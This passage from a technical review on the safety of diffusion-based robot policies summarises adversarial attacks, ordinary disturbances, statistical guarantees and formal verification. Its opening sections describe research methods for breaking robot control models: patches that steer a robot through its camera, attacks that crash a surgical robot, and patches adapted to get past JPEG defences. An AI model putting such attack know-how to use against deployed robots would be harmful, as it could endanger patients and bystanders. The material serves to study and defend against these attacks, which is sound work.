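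Physical robots are vulnerable too. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 620 trials on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, using artificial tissue. A diffusion policy for picking up pieces of foam succeeded in nine out of ten trials without interference, eight with random noise, five with a fixed alteration, and none when the alteration changed with each frame. Another attack, which resembled a change in lighting, also reduced its successes to zero.

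### Steering a robot through its camera

In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could drive a robot to a place they chose. They used four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, flying a simulated delivery drone, navigating a simulated home and driving a real wheeled robot along a corridor. For each task, they prepared four image patches in advance, one each for forward, backward, left and right. An operator watched the robot and held down a key to overlay a patch on its camera image. When the operator released the key, the policy resumed its normal behaviour.

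Four researchers each made ten attempts per task to reach a target that only they could see, and all 160 attempts succeeded. A more conventional attack, which tried to reproduce the policy's own response to a moved goal, failed all 160 times. The team found that on the block task, the policy had learned from demonstrations with one fixed goal and produced nearly the same actions wherever the goal was, so there was no useful response to reproduce.

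The individual patches were less reliable than the operators who switched between them. Yin and colleagues measured how often a patch shifted the average predicted action in the commanded direction, using 300 images per task and three sampling methods: the standard random sampler, DDIM and flow matching. The rate ranged from 65.8% for the simulated home to 100% for the drone. A patch with no systematic effect would score about 50%, so 65.8% is a weak effect. Operators compensated by watching the robot and switching patches to correct it. On the block task, the robot drifted steadily off course when the operator kept one patch active, but stayed close to the line when the operator could switch.

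The single-command rate was 97.3% with flow matching, which the physical robot used, and about 75% with the other two samplers. The operator results are broken down by task, not by sampler, so they don't show how easily someone could steer the real robot with a weaker patch.

### What the attacker needs

Yin and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the policy's weights when preparing the patches and could alter the camera stream while the robot was running. Each patch covered 25% of the image and could change a pixel by up to a quarter of its range, so anyone watching the feed would probably notice it. Smaller patches worked less well on the block task. When the patch covered 11% of the image, an operator could still steer but struggled to finish the task. At 2.8%, the operator could not steer, although 79% of predictions shifted in the right direction.

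It is realistic to assume that an attacker has the weights if a robot runs a published model. Keeping the weights secret gives some protection. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked π0, the flow-matching model of Black and colleagues, and its successor π0.5. A patch made for π0 caused π0.5 to fail only 8.9% of the tasks it could otherwise do, and a patch made for π0.5 caused π0 to fail 24.7% of the tasks it could otherwise do. But Jin and colleagues found that their lighting-like attack, prepared on a different type of policy, also disrupted π0 on the same surgical task.

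The assumption that an attacker can rewrite the camera stream is harder to justify. If a robot's camera is wired to its own computer, an intruder who could rewrite the stream might well be able to command the motors directly. Remote surgery is more exposed because the video may cross a shared network. A printed patch would require no network access, but *Beyond the Patch* (2026) points out that flat patches lose much of their effect when a camera on the robot's wrist keeps changing its viewpoint. Tae and Lee avoided this problem by putting their patch over the gripper, which stays in the same part of the wrist camera's view, but they pasted it into simulated images. Neither they nor Yin and colleagues tried a printed patch on a physical robot.

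### Why denoising does not remove the error

The denoising steps in a diffusion policy remove noise from the plan, so they do not remove an attacker's changes to the image. Every step reads the same encoded image. If an altered image leads the encoder to place a post 1 m to the left of its true position, further steps only refine a plan based on that wrong position.

Measurements support this explanation. Chen, Xue and Chen compared the encoder's output for 1,000 images before and after alteration. A successful attack moved the output much further than random noise did, while a failed attack on the block-lifting policy did not move it as much. The comparison covers only two policies and shows only a correlation. Yin and colleagues found that a longer denoising process gave no protection. On the block task, their patches pushed in the intended direction 98.5% of the time with 100 random denoising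 steps and 99.0% with a much shorter DDIM process.

An error introduced at only one step can persist. Tae and Lee gave the network an altered image at a single early step and the clean image at all the others. The deviation shrank at first and then grew about threefold.

The single-number calculation for the post behaves in a similar way. Four steps from a noise value of 0.5 lead to the left-hand route. Suppose that an altered image pushes the first step an extra 0.5 to the right, and the other three steps use the clean image:

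| After step | Clean image throughout | Altered image at the first step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.305 | −0.102 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.425 | −0.151 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.95 | 1.95 |

The second step moves both values towards the middle, which narrows the gap between them. The later steps move each value to the nearest route, and by then the altered value is on the right-hand side. The clean image cannot move it back, because the right-hand route is also a normal plan for that scene.

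### Ordinary disturbances

Robots also have to cope with changes that nobody intends. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten robot models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, while varying seven conditions, including lighting, camera position and the arm's starting pose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, applied 22 kinds of disturbance to the same tasks, each at three strengths, and ran 13,200 disturbed trials for each of seven models. Their results for π0 and π0.5 can be set beside the attacks by Tae and Lee, although the exact test conditions differ:

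| Model | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Different lighting | 94.2% | 79.6% |
| π0 | Main camera moved | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| π0 | Random patch, 2% of wrist image | 95.0% | 91.6% |
| π0 | Optimised patch, 2% of wrist image | 95.0% | 0.2% |
| π0.5 | Brighter or darker light | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| π0.5 | Strong motion blur | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| π0.5 | Optimised patch, 8% of wrist image | 97.3% | 0.7% |

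Strong motion blur does as much damage as a deliberate attack, and moving the camera does almost as much. Starting the arm in a different pose was even worse for π0, reducing its success rate to 6.6%. An attacker can do the same damage with a much smaller change and, in the takeover experiments, can also choose where the robot goes. For most operators, though, a knocked camera is more likely than an attack.

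Averaged over all the disturbances, π0.5 succeeded in 62.7% of trials, and the success rate of CogACT, a diffusion-based model, fell from 94% to 58.3%. Covering between 10% and 40% of the image reduced the seven models' success rates to about a third of normal on average. A patch that hides a quarter of the image can therefore cause failures by blocking the view alone, so experiments need a random patch for comparison.

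Some of the disturbances occurred after the model had produced its actions. Delaying commands by five time steps reduced the seven models' success rates to between 16% and 45% of their normal levels. A guarantee about the plan alone would not cover such disturbances.

Training can reduce many of these weaknesses. When Fei and colleagues trained a non-diffusion model on more varied scenes, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%.

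### Defences

A defence needs testing against an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and plans for it. Tae and Lee did this for JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from an image and may discard the attacker's changes with it. Compression at a medium quality setting reduced the share of solvable tasks that their patch broke from 99.8% to 2%. When they prepared a new patch with the compression in mind, it broke 28.7%. A better attack might break more.

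Jin and colleagues tried two defences on a surgical policy that does not use diffusion. With milder compression, success under the frame-by-frame attack rose from zero to three trials in ten, but the lighting-like attack still caused every trial to fail. Adversarial training, in which the policy learns from attacked images, lowered success without any attack from nine trials in ten to three, and the lighting-like attack still reduced it to zero. Neither defence has a proven bound, unlike the observation noise that Block and colleagues add.

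A person supervising the robot may also notice an attack too late. Jin and colleagues asked nine students to watch recordings of attacked trials and press a key when something looked wrong. They took 1.8 to 6.3 seconds on average, depending on the attack, and by then the gripper had moved 12 to 43 mm off course. The test was informal and the students were not surgeons, but errors of that size could matter a great deal in an operation.

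### What attacks can prove

One successful attack disproves the claim that a policy is robust to every 3% change, but if an attack fails, a different one may still succeed.

A policy that withstands one attack can fail under another. *RobustVLA* (2025) reported that π0 withstood disturbances better than two comparable models, and two earlier attack methods that Tae and Lee tried on it made it fail on only 13.2% and 25.3% of solvable tasks. Their own method made it fail on 99.8%, with the same weights. Chen, Xue and Chen saw something similar with the block-lifting transformer, which succeeded every time under one kind of attack and 2% of the time under another. The convolutional version survived all their image-wide attacks, but a better attack might still break it.

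A successful attack does not refute a probabilistic safety guarantee, which applies only if new runs arise in the same way as the test runs. An attacker who chooses the images violates this condition, so the guarantee no longer applies to the robot. Moving the camera can also violate the condition.

An attack that makes a robot fail its task does not necessarily cause physical harm. Under attack, π0 often closed its gripper on nothing and never reached the object, which may be harmless. In the surgical trials, the failures included snapped needles and a needle driven into the wrong part of the artificial tissue. In the corridor, Yin and colleagues could send the robot to the wrong place without it hitting anything. That robot also had a laser scanner connected to an emergency stop, which the patches could not affect because the scanner did not rely on the camera.

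## Statistical guarantees from sampled trials

Developers can run random trials to estimate how often a robot fails in ordinary use, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. Random trials can support a probabilistic guarantee even for a generator far too large to analyse, because the calculations use only the outcomes. The guarantee depends on the number of trials and how closely they resemble later use.

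### Counting failures

Suppose that each run past the post ends in a collision with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the other runs. The chance of $N$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^N$. A large $p$ would make such a record unlikely, and the largest $p$ that still gives it a 5% chance is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The developer can then claim with 95% confidence that the collision rate is at most 3/N. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean runs, and at four seconds each, the robot would have to drive for 139 days without a break.

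If one run ends in a collision, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million runs. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the calculation to any number of failures, and *CORE-RL* (2026) uses it to test learned controllers as black boxes. For example, seven collisions in a million simulations are compatible with a true rate of up to 13 in a million.

Simulated trials are easier to run, but the bound then applies only to the simulator. They can also be slow: *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports three weeks of simulations on a computer cluster to cover four situations at an intersection. One situation required 707.2 million runs to produce 1,028 failures, a rate of 1.45 in a million. Even rates this low matter for vehicles. In the worst case modelled in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a driving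 policy that failed at a rate of 1 in 100,000 in hazardous situations had a more than 3% chance of an accident within 9,100 hours. The same study says that demonstrating a rate of one in a million "may be very challenging".

The trials must also be independent. *CORE-RL* resets its simulator and draws fresh randomness for every trial. Independence is harder to achieve with a physical robot because, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, trials often share an operator, a setup or a stretch of continuous operation. For example, ten runs in the same afternoon light are weak evidence of how the robot will perform in the evening. The survey adds that changing the control rate or the observation history changes the system under test. A developer who makes such a change, or retrains the network, has to restart the trial count.

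### How many trials robot studies run

Most evaluations on physical robots use far too few trials to estimate how often rare failures occur. *HAF-VLA* (2026), which tests a flow-based policy on a humanoid robot, uses ten trials per task and describes its intervals as relatively wide. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the 95% intervals for every possible result of ten trials. Yu and colleagues' robot plugged in a charger in nine of ten trials, which by that list is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 60% and 98%.

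| Result | 95% bounds on the true success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% | *LLMs as MDP Designers* |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% | *LLMs as MDP Designers* |
| 20 of 20 | At least 83.2% | *Physical AI* |
| 38 of 50, a diffusion policy | At least 64.1% | *Physical AI* |

The sources use slightly different methods, so small differences between the rows mean little. Samples of this size can still reveal a large difference between two policies. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), the new method assembled a gear in 25 of 30 trials, while DP3, a diffusion policy that works from 3D data, did so in 4 of 30. The intervals for their success rates, 66.4% to 92.7% and 5.3% to 29.7%, are far apart. But distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy, according to *Physical AI*.

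The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, compared diffusion policies in blind trials run in random order, which keeps an operator's expectations from favouring one of them. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) supplements physical trials with simulation to reduce the cost of evaluation.

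### An error bound from ranks

Counting collision-free runs gives the same weight to a run in which the robot missed the post by a millimetre as to one in which it missed by a metre. Conformal prediction uses the size of the errors, and it can replace the proof, assumed earlier, that the controller stays within 0.2 m of the plan.

The developer runs the robot 200 times and scores each run by the largest distance between the plan and the executed motion. A new run brings the number of scores to 201. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201. It exceeds the 199th smallest of the 200 recorded scores only if it ranks 200th or 201st, which has a probability of 2/201, or just under 1%. The new score is therefore no larger than the 199th smallest recorded score with a probability of at least 99%.

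For $n$ recorded runs and an allowed error probability $\alpha$, the bound is the score with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 199th smallest score is 0.18 m and the plan stays 0.7 m from the post, the executed motion stays at least 0.52 m away with a probability of at least 99%. The argument assumes nothing about the network, the physics or the shape of the error distribution. It does need at least 99 runs for a 99% bound, because with fewer the required rank is higher than $n$.

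The choice of score determines what the bound covers. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which plans the motion of a robot balancing on a ball, calibrates its predictions of moving obstacles separately for each future time step. Covering a whole plan of 16 positions at 99% this way would require an error probability of 1%/16 for each position, and therefore at least 1,599 calibration runs. Using the largest error over the whole run as the score avoids dividing the error probability, but late positions, where errors are usually largest, then set the bound for early ones too. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an existing method that weights the error at each time step separately before taking the maximum.

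Robotics researchers quickly adopted conformal prediction. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) used it to keep a robot and a simulated car clear of other moving agents. Developers now also use it to calibrate alarm thresholds for runtime monitors.

### What the 99% does not cover

The 99% is an average over all the scenes that might arise. Suppose the floor is wet in one run out of 20, and the robot strays more than 0.18 m from its plan in a fifth of the wet runs but never in dry ones. The overall rate is 1%, as guaranteed, but someone who always uses the robot on a wet floor has a 20% risk. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) criticises existing methods for ignoring such differences and uses camera images to adapt the bound to local conditions.

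The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, so an unusually smooth set of 200 runs gives a bound that is too small. With continuous scores, the bound from a particular set has a 40% chance of true coverage below 99% and a 9% chance of true coverage below 98%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the bound in use has at least 99% coverage can take the largest of 299 scores, by the same calculation as for clean runs.

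Moving the camera or adversarially altering an image breaks exchangeability. Treating successive moments of a single run as separate cases also breaks it, because one error leads to the next. Sixteen positions from one run therefore do not count as 16 calibration runs.

If the robot followed one complete plan in each calibration run, the bound also does not apply to a robot that makes a new plan every second, because each new plan starts wherever the last one left the robot. Even if each of four successive plans has a valid 99% bound, the guarantee for the whole run is only 96%.

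A planner that chooses among candidates can break the guarantee even if its surroundings stay the same. Suppose it generates 100 plans, predicts how close each will come to the post and picks the one with the most predicted clearance. If each prediction has an independent 1% chance of being badly wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. Because the planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, it may well select one whose clearance it has greatly overestimated. A bound that holds for 99% of randomly chosen plans can therefore fail much more often for the selected ones.

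Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) address this problem in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*. They use an approximate model of the robot and a set of random planning problems. They score each problem by the largest deviation between model and robot over every plan that solves the problem in the model, so the score accounts for whichever plan the planner picks. They emphasise that the bound still averages over problems. Nobody can execute every possible plan, so in practice they score only a finite selection.

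### Parking with a calibrated tube

PlanCP (2023) was an early attempt to combine conformal prediction with a diffusion planner. According to *Diffusion Model for Planning* (2024), a review of the field, PlanCP aimed to reduce uncertainty while maintaining performance. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this line of work as measuring the uncertainty of a diffusion model's predicted trajectories.

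Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, go further and use the calibrated error to reject plans. Their system parks vehicles using overhead images. Its world model is a network that predicts how a compressed version of the image will change if the vehicle carries out given commands. A second network converts these predictions into positions and headings, and a third marks the unsafe areas in the current image.

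To calibrate the system, the team used 1,000 recorded trajectories held out from training. For each, it compared the predicted and actual motion over the whole planning period, 6.4 seconds for the car. It divided every error in position or heading by the largest training error for the same quantity and time step, so that metres and degrees became comparable, and used the largest result as the trajectory's score. At the 95% level, the rule selects the 951st smallest score. Multiplying this score by each of the largest training errors gives a margin for each quantity at each time step, and these margins form a tube around the predicted motion. With a trailer, the tube can be wide even when the predicted path is nearly straight, because a small error in the trailer's angle moves its far end a long way.

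The planner starts from a rough plan and makes many noisy variations, 192 at a time for the car. A safety check called the shield goes through each variation step by step. It keeps the longest opening stretch after which the vehicle could still brake to a stop with the whole tube clear of obstacles, and replaces the rest with braking. The planner then averages the variations, giving more weight to those that make better progress, and repeats this with less noise. The average of two safe plans may hit an obstacle, so the final plan goes through the shield again. The process resembles diffusion but uses no trained denoising network. The tube only requires a way to predict what a given plan will do, so in principle it could also check plans from a learned generator.

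The team ran 96 simulated parking tasks in each of three settings, the last of which was a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park:

| Success rate | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car, photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Shield without the tube | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Diffusion Policy | 9.4% | 0% | 30.2% |

The full system had no collisions or other violations in 288 trials. If the 288 tasks count as independent random draws, the true violation rate per task is at most about 1% with 95% confidence. Without the shield, 34.4% of the trailer trials were unsafe. With the shield but no tube, violations occurred in both of the simpler settings, which suggests the calibrated margins matter. The margins also raised the success rate.

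The theorem is weaker than this record because it allows one plan in 20 to fail. It covers a single plan that the vehicle follows without replanning, but in the tests the vehicle replanned every 0.2 seconds. One trailer manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds and involved more than 100 plans, and adding up a 5% risk for each would give no guarantee. The theorem also covers only the end of each 0.2-second interval, during which the vehicle can travel 30 cm at top speed. It assumes that the obstacles stay still, that the map of unsafe areas is conservative, and that a safe braking plan is available at the start.

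Kim and colleagues also point out the selection problem. Their coverage result holds for a single new trajectory that is exchangeable with the calibration set, not for all the candidates at once. Applying it to the plan the planner selects requires also assuming that this plan is exchangeable. That is a strong assumption, because the calibration trajectories came from recorded drivers and controllers, while the planner's choice depends on the predictions and on the tube itself.

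### Covering the probability or covering the set

A developer can also use sampling to estimate a reachable set, by simulating many starts, recording where the robot ends up and drawing a region around the results. A typical theorem limits the probability outside the region to, say, 0.1%. With ten flow steps, about one draw in 10,000 (0.01%) sends the robot into the post, so a region with one patch on the left and one on the right could leave out all these collisions and still satisfy the theorem.

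For a safety proof, the region has to be accurate in distance, so that every reachable state lies close to it. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, worked out when good coverage of the probability ensures this. Their result needs three conditions:

- The set of starts has no thin spikes or inward cusps.
- The sampling density is at least a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the uniform density everywhere in that set.
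- The velocity of the system has a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast neighbouring trajectories separate.

Let $R$ be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starts, $n$ the number of state dimensions and $T$ the duration. Every ball of radius $r$ around a reachable state then contains a probability of at least

$$\rho\left(\frac{r}{2R\,e^{LT}}\right)^{n}$$

provided $r$ is not too large. A region that misses less probability than this cannot miss such a ball entirely, so every reachable state is within $r$ of it. With uniform sampling, $LT = 1$ and an accuracy of a tenth of $R$, leaving out 0.03% of the probability is acceptable in two dimensions. In six dimensions, the region may leave out only about four parts in 100 billion.

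The number of samples rises accordingly. Liu and colleagues proved a lower limit that holds for every method of estimating the set from independent samples. With fewer samples than this, the method fails on at least one permitted system with a probability of more than 5%:

| State dimensions | Samples needed for an accuracy of R/10, with LT = 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 213 |
| 4 | 39,000 |
| 6 | 7.3 million |
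| 12 | 46 trillion |

Choosing the samples better reduced the error in the team's experiments but did not change how the number of samples needed grew with dimension. The method's conditions also exclude generators with Gaussian noise, unless the program discards draws far from the mean. With conformal prediction, 200 runs give the same 99% guarantee in any dimension, but that guarantee is only about probability.

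Diffusion models can themselves represent reachable sets. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion network on recorded states of a system. They then add a little noise to a state and measure the network's error in identifying that noise. The error is small for states like those in the training data and large for others, so a large error suggests that a state is unreachable. The estimated reachable set consists of the states whose error falls below a calibrated threshold. With 80% confidence in the calibration, this set leaves out at most 0.1% of the probability at every time step.

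The method worked on three systems, with observed miss rates of 0.08% for an oscillator with two state variables, 0.091% for a quadrotor with six and 0.008% for a chemical reaction with 8,192. Calibration provides the guarantee, so the oscillator's miss rate was 0.08% whether the network had learned from ten trajectories or a million. The extra training greatly changed the size of the set, which made the guarantee more useful. The set's overlap with the reference set, as a share of their combined area, rose from 7% to 88.7%.

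Huang and colleagues also bound the volume of the states that the estimated set leaves out, provided the starting density never falls too low. For the oscillator, the missed area is at most 0.004, while the set of starting states has an area of 4. This bound does not limit how far the missed states are from the estimated set, which is the quantity Liu and colleagues study. Checking the estimated set against an obstacle is also difficult, because it requires proving that every point in the obstacle scores above the threshold, which is another problem of verifying a neural network's outputs.

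### Why averaging fails with two routes

Randomized smoothing uses samples to protect a predictor against small changes in its input. For a network $f$ and an observation $x$, it adds normal noise to the observation, as Block and colleagues do, but repeats this many times and averages the results:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x+\varepsilon_i)$$

The noise hides small changes to $x$, so the average changes little. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested this on networks that predict the paths of other vehicles. At roundabouts, an attacking driver who deviated by at most 0.25 m raised one network's average error from 0.12 m to 4.99 m. Smoothing with 20 samples and retraining with noise on the vehicle's controls cut the error under attack to 0.49 m but raised the error without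 an attack to 0.38 m.

Averaging is dangerous when the predictions fall into distinct groups. Suppose that half of the robot's noisy plans pass 1 m to the left of the post and half pass 1 m to the right. If 12 of 20 samples go left and eight go right, the average path passes 0.2 m to the left of the post's centre and hits the post. The average is safe only if at least 15 samples go to the same side, which has a probability of about 4%. Smoothing therefore has the same fault as networks trained on squared error. Discarding the most extreme samples before averaging helps only a little, because neither route is an outlier.

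### Smoothing each route separately

Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, average within each group of predictions instead. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add noise to the observation many times and collect one prediction each time.
2. Sort the predictions into clusters, such as left-hand and right-hand plans.
3. In each cluster, discard the most extreme values of every coordinate and average the rest.
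4. Pick one of these averages at random, with a probability proportional to the size of its cluster.

When 12 plans pass to the left of the post and eight pass to the right, the robot goes left with 60% probability and right with 40%, and it passes the post at a distance of 1 m either way.

The method also comes with a certificate. For each cluster, the developer draws a box around most of its predictions. If one noisy prediction lands in the box with probability $p$, then after any change to the observation of size at most $r$, it still does so with a probability of at least

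$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. Further terms account for the choice of cluster and for the chance that too many samples miss the box. The certificate then states that, for every observation within distance $r$ of the original, the smoothed prediction lands in one of the boxes with at least a calculated probability. Since $p$ comes from samples, the statement also has a confidence level, which was 94% in the quadrotor test below.

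The guarantee weakens quickly as the permitted change to the observation grows. For example, suppose the method draws one cluster of 30 samples and discards the six highest and six lowest values, and $p$ is 90%. If the observation is unchanged, the certified probability is 97%. If it changes by half the noise spread, $p$ may fall to 78% and the certified probability to 51%. A box is only a range of predictions, so someone still has to check that everything in it is safe.

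Figueiredo and colleagues tested clustered smoothing on a network that predicts whether a driver will turn left in front of oncoming traffic or wait. They measured the distance between the smoothed distribution and that of the original network with noisy inputs. Across 200 situations, the distance was 3.80 for clustered smoothing, 4.70 for plain averaging and 5.18 for an earlier smoother that trims outliers and averages the rest. A smaller distance means that smoothing better preserves the network's predictions, whether or not those predictions match what real drivers do. A separate test used the predictions to decide whether an oncoming car should go first. Both cars went at once in 2.5% of cases with clustered smoothing, 7.5% with plain averaging and 16.5% with the earlier smoother.

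In a simulated quadrotor task with two gaps between obstacles, they report 90% fewer collisions with clustered smoothing than with the earlier smoother. The difference is smaller in the batch of 100 flights they show in detail, where the quadrotor crashed 10 times with clustered smoothing, 41 times with the earlier smoother and 36 times with the original controller. Neither test used a diffusion model, although the method accepts any predictor that can supply samples. The certificate applies to the controller's output at one moment, so it does not bound the chance of a crash during a whole flight.

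The certificate covers only the smoothed predictor, so a robot has to run that version instead of the original network. Drawing 30 samples from a generator with ten flow steps takes 300 network passes per plan. Each additional cluster can also weaken the bound.

Camera images are a greater obstacle. The driving network takes 18 numbers as input and the quadrotor controller takes six, but each image in the attacks by Chen, Xue and Chen contains 21,168. Changing each of these by 3% of its range gives a total distance of 0.03 × √21,168, or about 4.4 times the full range of a pixel. To keep this distance to half the noise spread, as in the example with 30 samples, the developer would have to add noise with a spread nearly nine times the full range of a pixel, which would make the image unrecognisable.

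## Formal proofs about the generator's own outputs

Sampling treats the generator as a black box, so it can miss rare failures. A formal verifier uses the network's weights to over-approximate its outputs for every input in a stated set, including inputs that random testing would almost never reach.

### Two straight lines around a bend

The layers of a network that multiply by weights and add are easy to handle. The difficulty comes from the nonlinear units between them. Suppose the verifier knows that the input $x$ of a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$. The verifier has to approximate only when this range crosses zero, because otherwise the ReLU is simply linear. A method called linear relaxation then encloses the bent graph between two straight lines:

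$$\alpha x \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. Every slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so the program can choose the one that produces the tightest result.

CROWN, a widely used verification method, combines these lines by working backwards from the output, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain. The output $F$ is a weighted sum of the units in the last layer. To find a lower bound on it, the program replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line. This gives a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier. The program repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs remain:

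$$F(x) \ \ge\ a \cdot x + b \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the box}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at a corner of the box, and finding that corner takes almost no computation. If the value there is positive, $F$ is positive throughout the box. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, but finding tight limits $l$ and $u$ for the units inside the network takes further passes.

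A flow step with a single ReLU shows how linear relaxation improves on interval arithmetic. The step $x - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ halves positive offsets and leaves negative ones unchanged, so for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ the true range is $[-1, 0.5]$. Interval arithmetic subtracts $[0, 0.5]$ from $[-1, 1]$ and returns $[-1.5, 1]$. With linear relaxation, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(x + 1)/2$, so the step gives at least $0.75x - 0.25$, which is at least $-1$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at least $x$, so the step gives at most $0.5x$, which is at most $0.5$. Both limits are exact here, but they would not be in a deep network, because each layer adds its own error.

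The program auto_LiRPA applies linear relaxation to any function made of operations it supports. These include multiplication, sine and softmax, so it can handle transformers, which methods for piecewise-linear networks can't do. However, straight lines only approximate these curves, which makes the bounds looser.

The full verifier, α,β-CROWN, adds a search to auto_LiRPA. It first looks for a violating input by following gradients, then tries to bound the whole box, and finally splits the box and bounds the pieces, tens of thousands at a time on a graphics card. It usually splits along the coordinate that most affects the bound. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

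### Zonotopes and the two copies of x

A zonotope is a set of points that share a list of unknown numbers, each between −1 and 1:

$$Z = \{\, c + G\beta \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\}$$

Here $c$ is the centre, and each column of $G$ describes how the point moves when one of the unknowns $\beta_i$ changes. Multiplying by weights and adding turns a zonotope into another zonotope exactly. For a ReLU whose input range crosses zero, the usual approximation is a band with parallel sides:

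$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \lambda x + \mu + \mu\,\beta_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}$$

The new unknown $\beta_{\text{new}}$ gives the position inside the band. A zonotope therefore gains one column for every ReLU that the verifier cannot settle.

In a flow step $x + \delta\,v(x)$, the same $x$ appears twice, which is what made interval arithmetic fail. A zonotope can keep the two copies linked. The velocity network starts from the zonotope for $x$, so its output depends on the same unknowns, along with the new ones. The verifier then adds the two matrices column by column:

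$$Z_{\text{next}} = \big\langle\, c + \delta c_v,\ \ [\,G \;\; 0\,] + \delta G_v \,\big\rangle$$

where $c_v$ and $G_v$ describe the velocity and the zeros make room for the new unknowns. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, prove that this rule encloses every exact flow step.

In the one-ReLU example, $x = \beta_1$ and ReLU(x) = 0.5β₁ + 0.25 + 0.25β₂. The linked step is 0.75β₁ − 0.125 − 0.125β₂, which ranges from −1 to 0.75. Treating the two copies as unrelated would give −1.5 to 1.25, which is worse than plain intervals. Repeating the step makes the difference clearer:

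| Steps | True range | Zonotope | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 0.5 | −1 to 0.75 | −1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | −1 to 0.25 | −1 to 0.59 | −2 to 1 |
| 10 | −1 to 0.001 | −1 to 0.20 | −6 to 1 |

The zonotope's upper bound falls more slowly than the true upper bound. A real velocity network has hundreds or thousands of ReLUs, and each one whose input sign the verifier cannot determine adds error at every step.

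### A formula for the robot

To prove that a plan is safe, the verifier needs the specification in a form it can compute. Signal Temporal Logic, or STL, attaches a time interval to each of its operators. For the robot and the post, with $p$ as the robot's position and times in seconds, the specification is

$$\varphi = \Box_{[0,4]}\big(\|p - p_{\text{post}}\| \ge 0.5\big)\ \wedge\ \Diamond_{[4,4]}\big(\|p - p_{\text{goal}}\| \le 0.3\big)$$

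The square means "always", the diamond means "eventually" and the wedge means "and". The interval [4,4] contains only the final moment.

The score that STL gives a trajectory follows from the formula by simple substitutions. "Always" and "and" become a minimum, and "eventually" becomes a maximum. For a plan with positions $p_1$ to $p_{16}$, this gives

$$R = \min\Big(\min_k \|p_k - p_{\text{post}}\| - 0.5,\ \ 0.3 - \|p_{16} - p_{\text{goal}}\|\Big)$$

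A developer can add this calculation to the end of the generator as a few extra layers. The verifier can then bound the formula's value over a whole box of noise draws. The gradient of $R$ also shows how to change a noise draw to improve the resulting plan.

This version of the formula covers only the 16 listed positions. If two neighbouring positions are 25 cm apart and each is exactly 0.5 m from the centre of the post, the straight line between them comes within 0.484 m of the centre. Requiring 0.516 m in the formula would keep the whole line at least 0.5 m away.

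### Certified guidance

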